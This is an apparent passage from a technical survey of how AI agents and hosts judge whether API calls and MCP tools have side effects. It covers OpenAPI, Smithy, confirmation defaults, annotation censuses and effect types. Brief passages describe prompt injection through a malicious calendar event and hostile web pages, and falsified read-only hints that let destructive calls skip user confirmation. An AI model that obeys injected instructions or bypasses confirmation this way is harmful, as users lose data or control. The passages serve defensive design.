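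The `security` field is the best clue here. `read:events` and `write:events` are scopes, which are named permissions that a user grants to a program. The specification's example, a pet shop, has `read:pets` and `write:pets`, but authors choose these names, and the word "read" has no special meaning in OpenAPI. A scope also shows only what permission a caller needs, so a developer who protects the whole calendar with one scope might require `write:events` even for listing events. An operation that needs only `read:events` gives better evidence of its effects, since a server that checks scopes carefully is unlikely to let it change an event.

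A server can also enforce scopes, in which case a token with only `read:events` works as a read-only credential. But an entry may list several alternative ways to log in, and the caller needs only one. If one of them is a plain API key, the key may carry full permissions, and the scopes listed beside it don't limit a caller who uses it.

The listed response codes are useful because the agent can see them before the call. A `201` would suggest that the operation creates something, but a `200` fits both a search and a deletion. Callbacks are the only part of the entry that directly describes an effect beyond the response, and they cover only requests that the service sends to other programs. The description of an operation that emails every guest could therefore omit `callbacks` and still be correct.

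The `deprecated` field would matter more if it were `true`, since callers should then avoid the operation. But the field doesn't include the reason. The author might have replaced a GET endpoint that deletes events with a proper DELETE endpoint, or might equally have replaced a slow search with a faster one.

### No standard field for side effects

OpenAPI 3.2.1 defines twelve fields for an operation. Besides those in the example, they are `tags`, `description`, `externalDocs`, `parameters` and `servers`. None of them specifies whether the operation is read-only, idempotent, destructive or reversible. An author can explain this in `description`, but only as free text. The HTTP method is therefore the only standard, machine-readable indication of effects, and it has all the weaknesses of HTTP methods in general. An API description can even be wrong about which methods exist, as Sahin and Arcuri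 showed when they found mismatches between descriptions and servers.

Version 3.2.1 of the OpenAPI Specification has a `query` field for the new QUERY method, which lets an author declare a safe request with a body. It also has `additionalOperations`, which accepts any other method. The OpenAPI Initiative illustrates this with a COPY operation that "Copies pet information based on ID" and returns a list of pets. From that description alone, an agent can't tell whether the call adds duplicate pets to the shop's records or only returns a copy of their details. IANA's registry lists COPY as unsafe, so the first reading is more likely.

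The `servers` field can show which system an operation will affect. One example in the specification lists separate development, staging and production servers, and another offers a free sandbox to anyone who uses the name `demo`. An agent could try `sync` on a staging or sandbox server before using it on real appointments, but it would first have to check the operation's own entry. A `servers` list attached to a single operation overrides the general list, so an agent that has chosen the staging server for everything else might still send `sync` to production.

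OpenAPI also lets authors add their own fields, called extensions, whose names begin with `x-`. The author of a calendar API could write `x-read-only: true`, but another company's software would ignore the field unless that company's developers knew what it meant.

### Description languages with labels for effects

Other languages for describing services have standard labels, and Smithy, which Amazon developed, has one of the clearest sets. Its *Behavior traits* defines `readonly` for an operation that is "effectively read-only" and gives `idempotent` the same meaning as in HTTP. An operation can't have both labels, because anything read-only is already idempotent. The labels therefore separate reads, changes that a client may repeat, and everything else.

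For everything else, clients should assume a retry is unsafe unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise, such as an error the author has marked as retryable. With this default, a forgotten label causes an unnecessary failure rather than a second payment.

A third label, `idempotencyToken`, marks an input field that holds an idempotency key. It is the only one of the three that requires anything of the service, which must recognise repeated keys and discard the duplicates for a period it chooses. Client software may also fill in the key automatically. *Behavior Traits*, in the documentation of Smithy's Ruby code generator, shows a generated client that creates a random key when the caller gives none. Neither `readonly` nor `idempotent` affects the generated code, so a developer who mistakenly labels a deletion `readonly` gets the same client as one who labels it correctly.

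Automatic keys protect only the retries that the client makes itself. If the agent starts a new call after a timeout without giving a key, the client creates a new key, which removes the protection.

An operation labeled idempotent may also return a different response when it is repeated. Smithy's *Resource traits* describes `CreateTable` in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, as idempotent, although calling it for a table that already exists returns an error. If a retry returns this error, the agent should check that the table exists and has the settings it requested, since a colleague may have created a different table under that name.

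Other systems draw the line in different places:

| System | Labels | What they mean | What a machine checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithy | `readonly`, `idempotent` | No effective change, or a repeatable one | That no operation has both labels |
| Protocol Buffers | `NO_SIDE_EFFECTS`, `IDEMPOTENT`, `IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN` | No side effects, repeatable side effects, or no information | Nothing by default, though some libraries use the labels |
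| OData | Function, action | No observable side effects, or possible ones | That the client uses the right HTTP method |
| GraphQL | Query, mutation | Fetches data, or changes it | That the request uses a field only where the schema allows it |
| AWS access levels | List, Read, Write, Tagging, Permissions management | The kind of access an action gives | Whether the caller may use that action, regardless of its level |

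Protocol Buffers is Google's format for describing data and services. Its option `idempotency_level` defaults to `IDEMPOTENCY_UNKNOWN`, so an agent can't tell from a missing label whether an operation only reads data or changes something. Connect, a family of libraries for such services, lets clients send a request by GET only if the operation is labelled `NO_SIDE_EFFECTS`. A wrong label does more damage than a misleading comment would, because caches and prefetchers may treat the request as safe.

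In OData and GraphQL, developers declare an operation's effects by choosing which category to put it in. If a calendar's developer puts `markAsRead` among the queries of a GraphQL service, the server reports no error, because it checks the shape of the request and not the code that answers it. The server may also run the fields of a query in parallel, whereas it runs the top-level fields of a mutation one after another. A change made by a query could therefore happen without warning and in an unpredictable order.

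AWS, Amazon's cloud business, assigns an access level to each action in its own services, so an agent doesn't depend on the judgment of thousands of separate developers. An administrator can allow only actions at the List and Read levels, and AWS will then refuse all others. But people at AWS classify the actions, and if they had put one that changes something under Read, the administrator's policy would allow it. Some Read actions also reveal secrets. `GetSecretValue`, for example, returns a stored password or key.

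### How the HTTP method became a default

OpenAPI's lack of a field for effects became a practical problem when companies began to let chatbots call other companies' services. OpenAI's custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that someone has set up for a particular purpose. An action connects one to an outside service through an OpenAPI description. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* defines an extension, `x-openai-isConsequential`, that controls when ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation:

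- If the field is `true`, ChatGPT asks before every call and offers no way to turn this off.
- If it is `false`, ChatGPT shows an "always allow" button.
- If it is missing, ChatGPT treats GET operations as `false` and all others as `true`.

An operation can change something without being "consequential", so an agent can't infer from `false` that an operation is read-only. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room, and an author might reasonably decide that adding an item to a to-do list is too minor to count. OpenAI's sample code does set the field to `true` on a POST operation that changes a to-do list, but the default would have produced the same result.

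Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has a similar rule and uses OpenAI's field to override it. Microsoft says Copilot normally shows the user what data it will send to an outside service and asks for permission before sending it. It offers an "always allow" option for GET requests but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE.

Now suppose that the calendar service has two operations whose methods give the wrong impression. `GET /events/{id}/delete` deletes an event, and `POST /events/search` only searches. The author has not added the extension to either. In Copilot, the false-safe error could unfold like this:

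1. The agent tries to call the deletion endpoint for event 7, and Copilot asks the user to approve the request.
2. Because the method is GET, the prompt includes "always allow". The user has approved many harmless GET requests and chooses it.
3. The choice covers the operation and not the particular event. When the agent later calls the endpoint for event 8, the service deletes that event without another prompt.

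The default therefore keeps the first check but lets the user remove all later ones with one click. The user's best protection is the text of the prompt, which Copilot takes from the developer's confirmation message or, if there is none, from the function's description. "Updates the calendar" might not warn the user as clearly as "Deletes an event" would.

With `POST /events/search`, Copilot asks the user before every search, and the user can't stop the prompts. Such unnecessary prompts are probably common, because developers often use POST for searches. OpenAI's default, taken literally, would also treat a QUERY request as consequential, although QUERY is a safe method.

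The author can correct both errors by setting the field to `true` on the deletion and `false` on the search. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains that the person building a custom GPT can paste the OpenAPI description into an editor, so the builder can also add labels to a service they didn't write. This helps when the service's developers don't know about the field. But the builder has a reason to choose `false` too often, because users dislike prompts and the user bears the loss if a call does damage.

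Labels can easily be wrong, even in Microsoft's own examples. Microsoft advises developers to set the field to `true` for any action with side effects in an outside system. But its next example sets `false` on `POST /reminders`, which creates a reminder, so the label is a false-safe error by Microsoft's own rule. The text in that example is also inconsistent, since the summary is about creating a reminder and the description is about creating a budget. The following example sets `true` on a GET request that only lists reminders, which is a false alarm. Microsoft presumably meant only to demonstrate the two settings, but developers often copy sample code.

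Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents, has a more direct setting. AWS's *Define OpenAPI schemas for your agent's action groups in Amazon Bedrock* describes `x-requireConfirmation`, which authors can enable or disable for each operation. Enabling it makes the platform ask the user for confirmation before running the operation, but doesn't indicate whether the operation changes anything. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in the data an agent reads make it misbehave. An author might therefore enable the setting for a search that could leak private appointments, so an agent can't treat it as proof that an operation writes data.

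### The default after custom GPTs

OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs on December 11, 2026, or on February 11, 2027 for workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. OpenAI wants creators of custom GPTs to move to plugins, which can combine instructions, files and connected apps. Custom actions do not move automatically, so creators have to set up and test a replacement for each one.

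In plugins, tools connect through MCP. ChatGPT is given a tool rather than an endpoint, so the HTTP method no longer affects how it treats a call. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require developers who publish a plugin to set three hints on every tool, including one for whether the tool is read-only. While developers are still testing a tool, ChatGPT treats it as a write if it lacks a read-only hint, and writes need confirmation by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*.

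The new default produces different errors when the author has added no labels:

| Operation | Method rule in GPT Actions | Developer mode |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /events` lists events | "Always allow" available | Asks: false alarm |
| `GET /events/{id}/delete` deletes an event | "Always allow" available: false-safe error | Asks |
| `POST /events/search` searches | Asks every time: false alarm | Asks: false alarm |
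| `POST /events` creates an event | Asks every time | Asks |

Developer mode removes the false-safe error but can raise false alarms by treating harmless tools as write tools. This happened to Taylor, who writes in *Quick Fix* that all his tools for the programmers' site DEV only fetched data, but ChatGPT displayed them as write tools until he added the hints. His experience suggests an advantage of the cautious default. A tool's author notices unnecessary warnings and can fix them in a few minutes, whereas nobody may notice that a deletion tool is wrongly treated as safe until an event disappears.

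The default still depends on authors labeling their tools honestly and carefully. If an author marks `delete_event` as read-only, the hint gives ChatGPT no reason to ask for confirmation. When a user approves a write in developer mode, ChatGPT can remember the choice, but only for that conversation, and it asks again if the user refreshes the page. This limits the damage from a careless click more than a permanent "always allow" does.

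For published plugins, OpenAI adds an automated review that may flag a hint as wrong, and the developer can then appeal. An earlier version of the guidelines, in OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation, also required a detailed justification for each hint and listed wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. The current guidelines no longer require justifications, but they do require a demo account with sample data if the service needs a login. A reviewer could use that account to call a supposedly read-only tool and check whether anything changes.

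ChatGPT's permission settings also do more than separate reads from writes. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reads, allow low-risk actions and allow all actions. An action may need additional review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Two operations with the same method can therefore be treated differently. For instance, creating a private reminder might count as low-risk, while OpenAI gives sending an invitation as an example of an action that may need review.

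### Turning an OpenAPI file into tools

Many developers already have an OpenAPI description and would rather convert it than write tools by hand. A typical converter makes one tool from each operation, and some information about effects gets lost on the way:

| In the OpenAPI file | In the tool | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| `operationId` | Name | The field is optional, so the converter may have to invent a name |
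| `summary`, `description` | Description | A length limit may force out a warning |
| `parameters`, `requestBody` | Input schema | The platform may not support every feature |
| HTTP method | No field of its own | Everything, unless the converter turns it into a hint |
| `security` | Handled outside the model | The model may not see which permissions the call uses |
| `callbacks`, `deprecated` | No standard MCP field | Everything, unless the converter adds it to the description |

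The documentation for both GPT Actions and Bedrock describes losses of this kind. GPT Actions limits each endpoint's description to 300 characters. An author shortening a long description might keep the operation's purpose and cut the sentence about emailing the guests.

Bedrock supports only part of OpenAPI 3.0 and doesn't accept `enum`, which restricts a parameter to a fixed list of values. Suppose the author of `sync` had added a parameter `direction` with the values `download`, `upload` and `both`. An agent could learn most of what it needs to know about the operation from that list. For Bedrock, the author has to put the values in the parameter's description instead. The model can still read them, but software that checks requests can no longer use the `enum` to reject other values.

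A tool generator may not pass on what each operation does, even when it has that information. Payload, a system for managing website content, has a plugin that generates tools to find, create, update and delete records. The feature request *MCP plugin* says that developers had no way to attach hints to these tools. It notes that Anthropic's Claude uses hints to group tools and to decide when to ask for confirmation. The plugin must have had the information that "find" only reads, because it created the tool, but the host had to infer this from the name.

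StackOne, which sells connections between agents and business software, derives the hints from the effects that each action's author declares, such as `read`, `write`, `delete` or `execute`. Its software marks a tool as read-only if every effect is a read or a search, and as destructive if any effect is a deletion. This is more reliable than guessing from the HTTP method, because even a `POST` request, such as `POST /events/search`, can have the effect `read`.

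But the rule can miss actions that overwrite data. If an author gives an action that moves a meeting only the effect `write`, the software marks the action as non-destructive, even though it overwrites the old time. OpenAI's guidelines would count overwriting as destructive. StackOne lets authors override the derived hints when a single effect can't describe an action, but they have to notice the problem first.

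A converter could also derive hints from the method, marking every GET operation as read-only and every DELETE operation as destructive. This would spare developers many false alarms of the kind Taylor met, but it would also turn `GET /events/{id}/delete` into a tool with an explicit read-only hint. To the host, the hint would look like the author's judgment, even though nobody had thought about the operation's effects. An agent that knows both the method and the hint shouldn't count them as independent evidence unless it knows that a person set the hint.

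Some servers avoid making hundreds of tools by offering one general tool that can call any endpoint. No single label fits every call, since the tool can both list and delete events. The host has to treat every call as a possible deletion or inspect each request itself. OpenAI bars published plugins from using this design to reach operations the developer has not listed for review, and requires a separate tool with its own hints for each operation.

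OpenAI's *Define tools* goes further and advises developers not to copy an internal API into tools without thinking about how people will use them. It also recommends recording what each tool can change and splitting an operation if its parts need different permissions or confirmations. For the calendar, this would mean replacing `sync` with two tools, perhaps `download_events` and `upload_changes`. A host could then let the agent fetch events freely and ask the user only before an upload that might overwrite a colleague's work.

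## Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

In MCP, a program called the server offers tools to the host. Each tool has a unique name and metadata that describes its schema, and the model selects which tools to call (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

Since the protocol's revision of March 26, 2025, a server can also attach annotations to a tool, including four hints about the tool's effects. These hints are mainly meant to help the host decide how careful to be. HTTP methods and API descriptions, by contrast, exist mainly to make requests work, so an agent learns about side effects from them only indirectly.

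### Four hints and their defaults

| Hint | What `true` means | Default | Nearest older declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | `false` | HTTP's safe methods, Meyer's queries |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (`false` means it only adds) | `true` | HTTP's DELETE, though PUT can overwrite things too |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | `false` | HTTP's idempotent methods |
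| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended range of outside parties | `true` | None in HTTP, though OpenAPI's `callbacks` overlaps slightly |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when a tool is not read-only. The Model Context Protocol's C# reference states this restriction for `destructiveHint`, and the documentation of Phantom, an MCP library for Elixir, states it for `idempotentHint` as well. Smithy forbids authors to combine its read-only and idempotent labels, but MCP lets them set both hints on a read-only tool, where the hints add no information.

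If a tool has no annotations, an MCP host should assume that it changes things, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside parties. This is more cautious than the Protocol Buffers convention, which treats a missing label as no information.

Because of these defaults, a hint gives the host new information only when it is `true` for `readOnlyHint` or `idempotentHint`, or `false` for `destructiveHint` or `openWorldHint`. Each of these values makes a tool look less risky. If a host applies the defaults, an author who forgets the hints can therefore cause only false alarms. The hints can make a tool look safer than it is only if the author sets one incorrectly.

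The hints are also worded more strictly than their counterparts in HTTP. HTTP defines safe methods as "essentially" read-only, but the definition of `readOnlyHint` has no such qualifier. `idempotentHint` rules out any additional effect from repeated calls, while HTTP's definition of idempotence covers only intended effects. If moving a meeting twice emails the guests twice, a careful author would leave `idempotentHint` at `false`, even though the request would count as idempotent in HTTP.

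Suppose the calendar service offers its operations as MCP tools and emails people only through `send_invitation`. A careful author might annotate the tools like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | `true` | Does not apply | Does not apply | Debatable |
| `create_event` | `false` | `false` | `false` | `false` |
| `move_event` | `false` | `true` | `true` | `false` |
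| `delete_event` | `false` | `true` | `true` | `false` |
| `send_invitation` | `false` | `false` | `false` | `true` |

None of the hints covers reversibility. `move_event` and `delete_event` have identical hints, although a move is usually much easier to undo than a deletion. `send_invitation` is marked non-destructive, even though nobody can take back an invitation.

Some authors use `destructiveHint` to fill this gap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines the hint as marking irreversible actions and recommends that hosts require explicit confirmation for them. A developer who follows that guide would honestly set the hint to `true` on `send_invitation`, while one who follows the protocol's own definition would just as honestly set it to `false`.

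The open-world value of `list_events` is debatable because `openWorldHint` also concerns what a tool brings back. An event may contain text from a stranger, which may carry a prompt injection. Model Context Protocol describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious event description, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Reading the calendar changed nothing by itself, but it gave the attacker a way to reach the code-running tool. The meaning of "outside" also depends on where the server runs, and could be anything beyond the user's machine or beyond a company's network.

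### What four yes-or-no fields leave out

A tool has one set of hints for all its calls, so the author of `sync` has to annotate it for its riskiest use. A host that follows the hints will then ask for confirmation before harmless downloads too. The Tool Annotations Interest Group, which includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, is considering whether to let servers provide annotations at runtime or attach them to a tool's response.

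The hints also contain too little information for an agent to recover from a failed call. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* points out that `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a payment is safe but can't supply an idempotency key. The hints also don't specify how to check whether a payment went through, how to compensate for it, or whether it commutes with another operation. A server can offer these things through parameters or extra tools, but the agent has to learn each server's method separately.

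The hints also describe each tool separately, although a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent can use. A tool that searches the user's email is fairly harmless alone, but an attacker may be able to steal the email if the agent also reads a web page containing hostile instructions and has a tool that can send data out. The host therefore has to detect dangerous combinations itself.

The Model Context Protocol had six independent proposals for changing its annotations by the time the interest group wrote its charter. Earlier ones included `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. The maintainers want to know how each new field would change what a host does. Authors can already put their own labels in the `_meta` field, but ordinary hosts will ignore labels they don't recognise, as happens with OpenAPI's extensions.

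### Why hosts should distrust the hints

Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients (the parts of hosts that talk to servers) to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Its C# reference adds that clients should never decide how to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server.

Whoever controls the server controls both the tool and its hints, and nothing in the protocol checks that they match. A malicious author has the most to gain from falsifying a hint that the host would act on, such as a `readOnlyHint` that lets a call skip confirmation. During the original design discussion, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even `title`, which only supplies a display name. The maintainers now see less danger in `title`, since the worst outcome is a misleading name.

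If a host ignores a server's hints and applies the defaults, it treats every tool as possibly destructive. The user gets more prompts, but the host doesn't mistake any more unsafe tools for safe ones. The HTTP standard deals with the same problem by making website owners responsible for keeping GET safe, whereas MCP puts the burden on the host, which has at least some control over what happens next.

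The weak point in the rule is the word "trusted". A company has good reason to rely on hints from servers it runs itself, unlike a person who has installed a stranger's server from the internet. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. The rule excludes almost nothing in those clients, because agents normally use only installed servers.

Even an honest author can publish inaccurate hints by misunderstanding a hint or forgetting to update it when the code changes.

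### What 98,291 tools declare

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, by Artem Trofimov and Boris Novikov, counts the hints on servers in MCP's official registry. Their snapshot of July 27, 2026 had 18,688 servers, of which 9,234 listed an address for connecting over the internet. They asked each of these for its list of tools. Just over half, 4,838, returned at least one tool, and almost all the others failed to connect.

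At first sight, authors seem to use the hints well, since only 26.0 percent of the tools had none. But a single publisher ran 1,274 of the servers and supplied 45.0 percent of the tools, all with all four hints set. Removing that publisher changes most of the results:

| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
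| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a read-only tool | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Tool declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Each hint can be true, false or missing, which gives 81 possible combinations. The tools used 66 of them, but the combination in the third row covered 39.9 percent of all tools. By simple arithmetic, about nine in ten of the tools with that combination came from the largest publisher. A host learns from it only that the author declares the tool read-only, because the destructive and idempotent hints don't apply to read-only tools and `true` is already the default for `openWorldHint`.

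Developers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8 percent of tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, so the hint applied to only 12.9 percent of all tools. Most of that 12.9 percent were declared to make only additions, and 3.1 percent of all tools were declared destructive.

That last figure describes declarations, not behaviour. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so the census can't show how many hints were right. An agent also can't take 3.1 percent as the chance that an unknown tool destroys something, since tools without hints may do so too. The researchers don't treat the values as evidence of what developers intended, because a template or converter may have filled in the fields without anyone considering the individual tool. There is some sign that developers did consider individual tools, since 76.7 percent of servers with several tools and at least one hint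 used more than one combination of hints.

The census covers only servers that clients reach over the internet. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) covers servers that users install on their own computers. Afsar drew 400 of these at random from the registry and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 that started properly offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no annotations. Afsar used the same method on 24 reference and popular servers and found that 41.5 percent of their tools had none, so studies of well-known servers probably make annotations look more common than they are.

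Afsar also found that 72 of the 194 servers that offered any tools annotated every tool, and the other 122 annotated none. An earlier run found four servers that annotated only some of their tools. Still, a missing hint usually reflects the habits of the server's author and shows little about the particular tool. If `delete_event` has no hints, `list_events` on the same server probably has none either.

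*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports annotations on an even smaller share of tools, 325 of 1,856 (17.5 percent). Across samples, the share of tools without annotations ranges from about a quarter to more than four fifths.

### How often a description differs from the code

An agent that finds no hints still has the tool's name, parameters and description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested whether these match what the code does. They collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and built a program that works in four steps:

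1. It extracts the name, parameters and description that a model would see.
2. It collects the tool's code, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep, and lists sensitive operations such as sending data over a network or deleting files.
3. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent, and separately asks whether they are inconsistent.
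4. If the two answers differ, it asks the model to settle the disagreement.

Asking two opposite questions matters because the model's answer depends heavily on the wording. On real tools that the researchers had checked by hand, the first question alone found 47 percent of the inconsistencies. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were wrong.

The program found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which was 9.93 percent of all the tools and 11.2 percent of the 17,030 that had a description to compare. At least one inconsistent tool appeared on 35 percent of the servers, but 183 servers accounted for 60 percent of the inconsistencies. An agent that finds one wrong description on a server therefore has some reason to doubt the server's other descriptions.

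Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 percent of the faults, or about 473 tools, which is 2.8 percent of the tools that had a description. This category combines changes to stored state, leaks of data, and heavy use of resources such as disk space. In a larger share of the faults, 35.4 percent, the description promised something that the code couldn't do.

The rate for undeclared state changes alone could be lower than 2.8 percent, because that figure includes leaks and heavy resource use, or higher, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool under one main fault even if it had several. One tool, for example, was described as running queries "safely" on a database of salaries, but it accepted any SQL command and saved the resulting changes, which is both a false promise and an undeclared state change. Another was supposed only to save generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's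 permissions.

The published rate of 11.2 percent is probably a little too low. To check the program, the researchers examined 200 tools it had called inconsistent and 200 it had called consistent. They found eight mistakes in the first group and five in the second. From this they calculate that the program finds 97 percent of inconsistencies, but that figure holds only for a sample split evenly between the two groups. In the full collection, the program called about 15,100 tools consistent. If 2.5 percent of those verdicts are wrong, as in the sample, the program missed about 380 inconsistent tools and found only about 83 percent of the total. The true rate would then be closer to 13 percent, though five mistakes are too few for a precise correction.

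Shi and colleagues tested tool descriptions, not hints, so none of these figures is a false-safe rate for `readOnlyHint`. A tool with a vague description may still have the right hint, and a well-described tool may have a wrong hint copied from a template. A direct measurement would check whether the code of tools marked read-only changes anything. Waghmare and Sufi come closest by comparing hints with their own draft ratings, but those ratings are too uncertain to give an error rate.

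### What hosts do with the hints

Even an accurate hint protects the user only if the host acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts to find what they do by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. Twenty-five were applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced each host's code, and a second agent from another company checked 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

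| What the host does by default | Hosts |
|---|---|
| Asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Decides from the annotations | 1 |
| Lets a language model decide | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

A destructive hint made no difference on 39 of the 41 hosts. Seven of these ask for approval with or without the hint, and the other 32 have no approval step and ignored it. Those 32 include all 16 SDKs and well-known applications such as Cline, Goose and LibreChat, although most of the SDKs let programmers add an approval step themselves.

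VS Code, one of the seven clients that ask the user before running a tool, doesn't ask for tools marked read-only, so a wrong `readOnlyHint` there can remove the user's only chance to stop a call.

OpenAI's Codex CLI is the one host that uses annotations to decide whether to ask the user for approval. It asks unless a tool is marked non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world. With the calendar's hints, it would let `create_event` run but ask before `send_invitation`, because the invitation reaches outside parties. Checking `openWorldHint` as well as `destructiveHint` therefore catches an irreversible action that `destructiveHint` alone would miss.

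These results don't extend to every product, because the survey's main sample excludes closed-source hosts such as ChatGPT, whose developer mode does act on the read-only hint. Model Context Protocol describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of annotations. It also reports that no MCP client lets users filter tools by their hints or shows the hints when asking for approval. The closest feature in regular use is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users turn on.

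Yao and colleagues then estimated what would change if hosts followed MCP's cautious defaults. They paired each host with 269 tools that they had classified as destructive, drawn from a sample of the registry, and counted the pairs in which a call would run without a person's approval. They also counted how often the user would be asked about tools that had looked destructive to their search program but turned out not to be. For the 25 applications, the results were:

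| Host behaviour | Destructive tools that run without approval | Non-destructive tools that prompt the user |
|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on questions from the server | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a tool is annotated read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

As the second row shows, hosts would gain little by relying on servers to ask for confirmation, because few servers do. The rule in the third row produces a large gain, partly because so many tools lack annotations and a deletion tool with no hints triggers a prompt.

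The remaining 5.4 percent consists of pairs in which the tool is labeled safe and its server doesn't ask for confirmation. Some of these labels may be correct under MCP's definition, which lets an author mark an action that only adds something as non-destructive, whereas Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive. Hosts could catch more of these actions by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but users would then see even more prompts. The 5.4 percent covers only tools that the search program picked out. If the destructive tools it missed were included, the share across all 41 hosts would be at least 10.6 percent.

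The proposed rule would cause many false alarms, and the 82.6 percent figure doesn't account for all of them. The search program generally skipped tools whose names begin with words such as "get" or "list", unless something else about them looked dangerous. Under the rule, an unannotated `list_events` would also prompt the user on every call. The tool's author could prevent this by adding one correct hint, but most hosts in the survey currently give authors no reason to add it, because they never prompt the user.

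## Effect types: declarations a machine checks

An MCP hint can be wrong because nothing checks it against the tool's code. In a few programming languages, a function's effects are part of its type, and the compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects a program whose code doesn't match its types.

In most languages, a function's type describes only what the function accepts and returns. A function that takes a list of events and returns a number has the same type whether or not it also deletes the events. An effect type states which kinds of side effect the function may have.

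The strictest effect type allows no effects. A function is pure if its result depends only on its arguments and running it has no side effects. Adding up the hours in a list of events is pure. Asking a server for the list isn't pure, even if the request only reads data, because the answer may change. Purity is stricter than Meyer's rule, which lets a query read any data as long as it doesn't change anything.

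### Two Haskell signatures

Haskell is probably the best-known language that separates pure functions from all others. A signature is the line that gives a function's name and type:

```haskell
busyHours   :: [Event] -> Int
fetchEvents :: Day -> IO [Event]
```

`busyHours` takes a list of events and returns a whole number. `fetchEvents` takes a day and returns a list of events, but its result is marked `IO`, short for input and output.

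A caller can conclude from the first line that `busyHours` doesn't touch the calendar, send anything or look at the clock. The same list always gives the same number, so a program can run the function again, skip it if nobody needs the result, or reuse an earlier answer. The type doesn't rule out the function running forever or stopping with an error.

The type of `fetchEvents` shows only that the function may contact the outside world and that its result may change from one call to the next. The function might just read the events, or it might also delete them and email the guests.

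The compiler keeps the two kinds apart by treating `IO [Event]` as a recipe for getting a list, which only another `IO` operation can carry out. If a programmer tries to fetch more events inside `busyHours`, the code has a recipe where it should have a list, and the compiler rejects it.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, apply this to a public calculator. A language model writes a Haskell program for each question, and the program must have the type `Int`, a whole number. If a user asks it to delete all files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the model may write a program that does both, but the compiler rejects it before it runs because the deletion command has an `IO` type. Zhou and colleagues write that the type also forbids exceptions, but this isn't true in standard Haskell, where a pure function can still throw one by dividing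 by zero.

### How effects add up in Koka

The single mark `IO` covers printing a line and wiping a disk. Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, describes a language whose function types name the kinds of effect separately. Three calendar functions might have these types, in slightly simplified form:

```
fun busy-hours(events : list<event>)  : total int
fun fetch-events(day : string)        : <net,exn> list<event>
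fun save-report(day : string)         : <net,exn,fsys> ()
```

The label `net` means network use, `fsys` means file system use, and `exn` means the function may raise an exception, an error that interrupts the program. `total` means no effects. The empty brackets `()` mean that `save-report` returns nothing useful.

`save-report` calls `fetch-events`, passes the list to `busy-hours` and writes the resulting number to a file. Its effects are the union of the effects of everything it calls:

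1. `fetch-events` contributes `net` and `exn`.
2. `busy-hours` contributes nothing.
3. Writing the file contributes `fsys` and a second `exn`, which adds nothing new.

If the author leaves `fsys` out of the declared type, the compiler rejects the function. If the author declares no effects, the compiler works them out from the code. If a colleague later changes `busy-hours` so that it reports its result to a server, the declared type `total` no longer fits, and the program won't build until someone corrects the type or the code. The same change would leave an MCP hint out of date without causing a build error.

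A function can also remove an effect by handling it. If `save-report` catches every exception and writes "no data" to the file instead, `exn` disappears from its type. Leijen guarantees that a function without `exn` never raises an unhandled exception. A function can also use temporary storage and still count as pure, if the compiler can verify that the storage doesn't outlive the call. This allows some of the harmless internal changes that Meyer left to programmers' judgement.

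Koka's labels still don't match the distinction an agent most often needs:

| Operation | Read-only | Haskell | Koka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up hours in a list already in memory | Yes | Pure | `total` |
| List the events on a server | Yes | `IO` | `net`, `exn` |
| Delete an event on a server | No | `IO` | `net`, `exn` |
| Write a report to a local file | No | `IO` | `fsys`, `exn` |

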